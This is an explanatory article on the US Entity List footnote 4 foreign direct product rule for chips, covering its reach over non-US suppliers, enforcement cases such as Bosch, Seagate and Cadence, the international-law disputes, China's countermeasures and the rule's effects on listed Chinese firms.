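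The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center later starts providing significant computing power to such customers, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one. BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial for most footnote 4 sales. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show customers.

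The November rule tightened controls on the chips themselves in two other ways. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company that meets reporting requirements. BIS also gave some chip designers fewer ways to overcome the presumptions that apply when foundries and packaging companies export advanced logic chips. This change can affect designers that are not on the Entity List, whereas footnote 4 applies only to designers that BIS has named.

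In the same rule, BIS amended Part 734 of the EAR, which contains the footnote 4 product and end-user tests. But the changes it announced concern data centers, destinations, foundries and the formal repeal of an unenforced 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, not those tests.

The parent-company test also limits the effect of suspending the Affiliates Rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a BIS rule that took effect in November 2023, had already widened the controls on advanced chips. By December 2024, the advanced computing rule applied worldwide to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, according to a BIS chart. An unlisted Sugon subsidiary in Vietnam therefore still cannot freely buy a leading AI processor while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The suspension matters more for ordinary processors, memory and other parts below the advanced-chip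 thresholds, which the subsidiary can generally buy without a license if they are not going on to Sugon or another listed company.

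## How the rule binds companies outside the United States, and its effects

A supplier with no American office, staff or shareholders can need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell to a footnote 4 entity, because the EAR control the item and whoever ships it must comply. BIS confirmed in its answers on the Huawei rule that footnote 1 binds US and non-US companies alike, and footnote 4 has the same structure.

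BIS acted on this view in June 2026 against Robert Bosch, the German engineering company. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had sold Huawei $72.4 million worth of motion and pressure sensors and automotive software. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), Bosch made the sensing parts for nine of the eleven sensor models in Germany, using another non-US company's machines to deposit thin crystal layers on silicon wafers. Those machines were the direct product of US technology or software under the listed codes. The sensors were EAR99 goods, the least sensitive class. Bosch admitted 109 violations.

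The software's connection to the United States was even less direct. One subsidiary tested each new version on microcontrollers from a non-US company, and those chips were the direct product of listed US technology or software. BIS treated the chips as a major component of the "plant" that produced the software.

### What a supplier has to find out

The supplier has to trace its production tools, and those its contractors use, back to the technology behind them. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, the hard drive maker assessed only the last stage of manufacturing for its sales to Huawei, although the rule covers every stage. One of the machines that brought its drives under the EAR was a laser system that checks disk surfaces for pits and bumps. It was a direct product of technology under 3E991, which is also on the footnote 4 list, so drives inspected on it would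 also meet the footnote 4 product test.

A factory manager cannot see from a machine which country's technology went into it. In practice, toolmakers and contractors pass the information along in letters and certifications, and the Bosch order shows how a company can receive them for years without acting:

- In September 2020, a contractor that assembled and tested Bosch's chips wrote that Bosch should assume its equipment triggered the rule. A Bosch executive signed an inaccurate reply.
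- In February 2021, the maker of the deposition machines asked a Bosch plant to certify that it would not use them to produce goods for footnote 1 entities. A compliance employee correctly advised the plant not to sign unless it could keep those products away from Huawei. The executive then sent the plant an older email with the wrong advice, and the plant signed.
- In June 2023, a prospective chip supplier refused to let its products go to Huawei and cited Seagate's fine. The subsidiary's managing director concluded that it was an unsuitable supplier.

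The wrong advice came from an employee who had confused the foreign direct product rule with the de minimis rule. The employee told the subsidiary that nothing changed as long as its products contained less than 25 percent US content and none of that content fell under the listed codes. Bosch's internal system blocked Huawei orders, but compliance staff relied on the email to release them. Other employees signed certifications about footnote 1 entities without understanding that Huawei was one.

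The supplier also has to investigate its customers. A company that goes ahead with a transaction knowing that someone has supplied a component illegally, or is about to, can break a separate rule, General Prohibition 10. That rule also bars the company from storing, financing or servicing the component. One license can cover several companies in a supply chain, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expects companies relying on it to have written confirmation of the license and its conditions.

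Such inquiries can be extensive. After BIS tightened its foundry rules in November 2026, TSMC called for closer scrutiny of Chinese customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The checks also cover orders placed through intermediaries in Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia.

### Penalties and commercial pressure

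For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes, for which individuals face up to 20 years in prison.

It is difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. A denial order is a stronger threat, because it bars a company from transactions involving items subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with those items. When BIS imposed one on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, ZTE announced within weeks that its main operations had stopped. BIS imposed a suspended five-year denial order on Seagate, and it can impose a one-year order on Bosch if Bosch does not pay its fine. BIS can also put a foreign supplier on the Entity List.

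Most companies comply without being threatened. Within weeks of the August 2020 Huawei rule, two of the three makers of hard drives had stopped selling to Huawei, and BIS listed STMicroelectronics and Micron among the chipmakers that had also halted shipments. Seagate, the third maker, kept selling and became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives. Its sales of them to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020.

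Companies can apply for a license, but BIS has recently granted few. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, all for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. The previous administration had granted more than 2,100, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The report does not separate footnote 4 entities from the rest.

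### Enforcement so far

None of the five main penalties announced between 2023 and mid-2026 for supplying listed Chinese technology organizations rests on footnote 4.

| Company | Announced | Penalty | Sales at issue | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | $300 million | 7.4 million hard drives for Huawei, worth $1.1 billion | Footnote 1 |
| Cadence | July 2025 | $95 million to BIS; over $140 million including the criminal case | $45.3 million of chip design tools for the National University of Defense Technology | Ordinary Entity List rule |
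| Exyte | January 2026 | $1.5 million | Transfers to SMIC | Ordinary Entity List rule |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $252 million | $126 million of chipmaking equipment for SMIC | Ordinary Entity List rule |
| Bosch | June 2026 | $36.2 million | $72.4 million of sensors and software for Huawei | Footnote 1 |

Cadence is the only one of these cases that involves footnote 4 entities. BIS (2025) describes how the American company sold design tools to the defense university through an alias, "Central South CAD Center", between 2015 and 2020. Some of the equipment was on the university's campus. Cadence eventually froze the account, but then agreed to move the contracts to Phytium and transferred some of the technology there. Phytium was not on the Entity List until April 2021, after those transfers, so the violation was apparently that Cadence passed on tools it had already exported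 illegally. All of this happened before footnote 4 existed. Cadence pleaded guilty in the criminal case, and Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) reports that BIS and the Justice Department each suspended part of their fines to reach the combined total.

In the SMIC cases, too, only the older origin and de minimis tests applied, because BIS had not yet written a foreign direct product rule for equipment bound for SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty*. BIS penalized Exyte, a German company, because its Chinese affiliate had caused unlicensed transfers of items subject to the EAR, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) explains.

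The fines differ greatly as a share of sales. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, the maximum, according to BIS (2026), while Seagate paid about 27 percent and Bosch half. Bosch had reported itself, which the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* gives as one reason for not prosecuting. Bosch still had to surrender $11.4 million in profits, but $3.6 million of that counts toward the fine, so its total cost was about $44 million.

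The largest unresolved case is the inquiry into TSMC. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. This inquiry does not concern footnote 4 either, because Sophgo received its footnote 4 designation only in January 2025, after TSMC had stopped supplying it. It concerns the advanced computing rule and, if TSMC knew or should have known that the chips were for Huawei, footnote 1.

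Companies may have broken the footnote 4 rule even though BIS has not penalized any under it. BIS penalized Seagate about a year and a half after its last illegal sale and Cadence more than four years after, so cases from 2023 or 2024 may still be under investigation. BIS has also had other priorities. Kharon notes that almost all of BIS's early 2026 cases on chip exports to China involved SMIC.

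### Whether international law permits it

A state can normally enforce its laws only on its own territory, but it can make rules about some conduct elsewhere. The accepted grounds are that the conduct happens partly on its territory, is by one of its nationals, has substantial effects on its territory, or threatens its essential security. The first two clearly do not cover a South Korean company that ships memory to Malaysia for a Sugon server.

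The United States bases the rule's reach abroad on the origin of the technology. Supporters argue that a country may set conditions on the use of technology it allows to be exported, and that a factory accepts those conditions when it buys the tools. They can also invoke security as a ground for jurisdiction, since BIS imposed footnote 4 out of concern about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Another possible argument comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to legislate about conduct abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it.

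European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin gives a state no authority over people who hold them abroad. A Dutch court considered whether nationality, effects in the United States or national security justified the controls, and ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its equipment despite them. The United States withdrew the controls that November, so the dispute ended without an international ruling.

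The consent argument is weakest for companies far down the supply chain. Bosch signed certifications for its suppliers, but a promise to a supplier is a private contract, and breaking it does not by itself allow a foreign government to fine the company. A company that buys a used Japanese tester may never have promised anything. The security argument is weaker for a low-end chip in a SenseTime camera than for a processor going to a weapons laboratory.

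Allied governments have resisted much less than they did in 1982. None is known to have ordered a company to ignore footnote 4. The European Union's blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with certain foreign laws, covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR.

### China's response

China challenged the October 2022 package, including footnote 4, at the World Trade Organization on December 12, 2022. It argued that the controls broke rules against export restrictions and discrimination between trading partners. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to decide national security questions. WTO law lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, and the United States reads this to mean that the member alone decides. A WTO panel rejected that reading in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia. China's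 complaint had not produced a ruling by late 2025. Even if China won before a panel, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which stopped functioning in December 2019, and this would leave the case unresolved.

China's laws put more direct pressure on suppliers. Blocking rules issued in January 2021 let its Ministry of Commerce forbid compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' trade with third countries. If a business then obeys the foreign law anyway, a Chinese company harmed as a result can sue it. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, also allows lawsuits against those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures. A South Korean memory maker with a factory in China could therefore face a US penalty for supplying Sugon or a Chinese lawsuit for refusing.

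In October 2025, China announced an extraterritorial rule of its own. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to ship certain goods between other countries if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. This resembles the US de minimis rule, but the threshold is 250 times lower. The Chinese rule also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for processing rare earths or making magnets, which is essentially a foreign direct product rule. China's rule is hard to reconcile with the objection that a state has no jurisdiction abroad merely because a material or technology originated there.

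Most of the foreign provisions of China's rare-earth rule were due to take effect on December 1, 2025, but in November China suspended the rule until November 10, 2026, as part of the trade truce. Its status after that date is less clear. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to extend the broader arrangement until January 10, 2027, which makes a continued suspension likely. But two export control extensions that China announced did not cover the rare-earth rule. The one announced on November 9 concerned 16 US entities, and a later one, reported in People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026), concerned gallium, germanium, antimony and other materials bound for the United States.

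### Effects on the listed companies

The best-known targets of Footnote 4 have continued to do business. Higon, now usually spelled Hygon, reported revenue of 5.1 billion yuan in 2022, 6.0 billion in 2023 and 9.2 billion in 2024. Sugon's revenue was roughly flat, at 13.0 billion yuan in 2022 and 13.1 billion in 2024.

The footnote's own effect is hard to judge from these figures. Chinese government bodies and state companies have been replacing foreign processors with domestic ones, which raises Hygon's sales whatever happens to its costs or technology. Export controls can also help a company in its home market by removing foreign competitors. Revenue does not show whether Hygon had to use an older manufacturing process, pay more for each chip or draw on stockpiles. The 2019 listing had already hurt Hygon, which had licensed processor designs from AMD, because AMD stopped providing new technology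 that year. Phytium and the developers of the Sunway processors have published much less about their sales and suppliers. Phytium's main known loss was its access to TSMC, in 2021.

It is also hard to judge the rule's effects from Chinese supercomputers. China's two best-known exascale machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, were reportedly running by 2021, so their builders had obtained the processors before footnote 4. In December 2023, the Guangzhou center unveiled Tianhe Xingyi, which it described as a domestically designed system more capable than Tianhe-2. China could therefore still build large machines, but it had stopped submitting its leading systems to the TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers. Without comparable measurements, outsiders cannot tell how much slower, more expensive or less efficient the newer machines are than they would have been with foreign parts.

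Diversion through intermediaries weakens the rule by an unknown amount. The defense university used an alias for years to buy from Cadence, and Sophgo's orders show how a foundry's chips can end up with a customer it is not allowed to supply. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The case shows how large diversion can be, but it concerns American servers, not foreign-made goods under footnote 4. BIS completed 1,840 checks on end users in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Foreign-made goods are harder for BIS to track because a shipment from Taiwan to China does not require a US customs filing.

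No published study appears to isolate the effect of footnote 4. Timing cannot separate its effect from those of the advanced computing and supercomputer rules, which took effect on the same day. If a Chinese center lost access to a leading AI chip soon afterward, all three could have been responsible. The footnote's effect should be clearest for ordinary foreign-made goods, such as memory, low-end processors and network parts, that the other rules did not cover and that suppliers had not already chosen to stop selling.

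A study could also compare the products of Chinese AI chip designers with and without the footnote. Some designers without it still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, 2026, a source told Reuters in the report carried by The Straits Times, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Footnote 4 designers such as Cambricon and Biren had needed a license for any chip from TSMC's factories since they received the footnote. A comparison over those years would have to account for how BIS chose which designers to name, since it may have chosen the most advanced.
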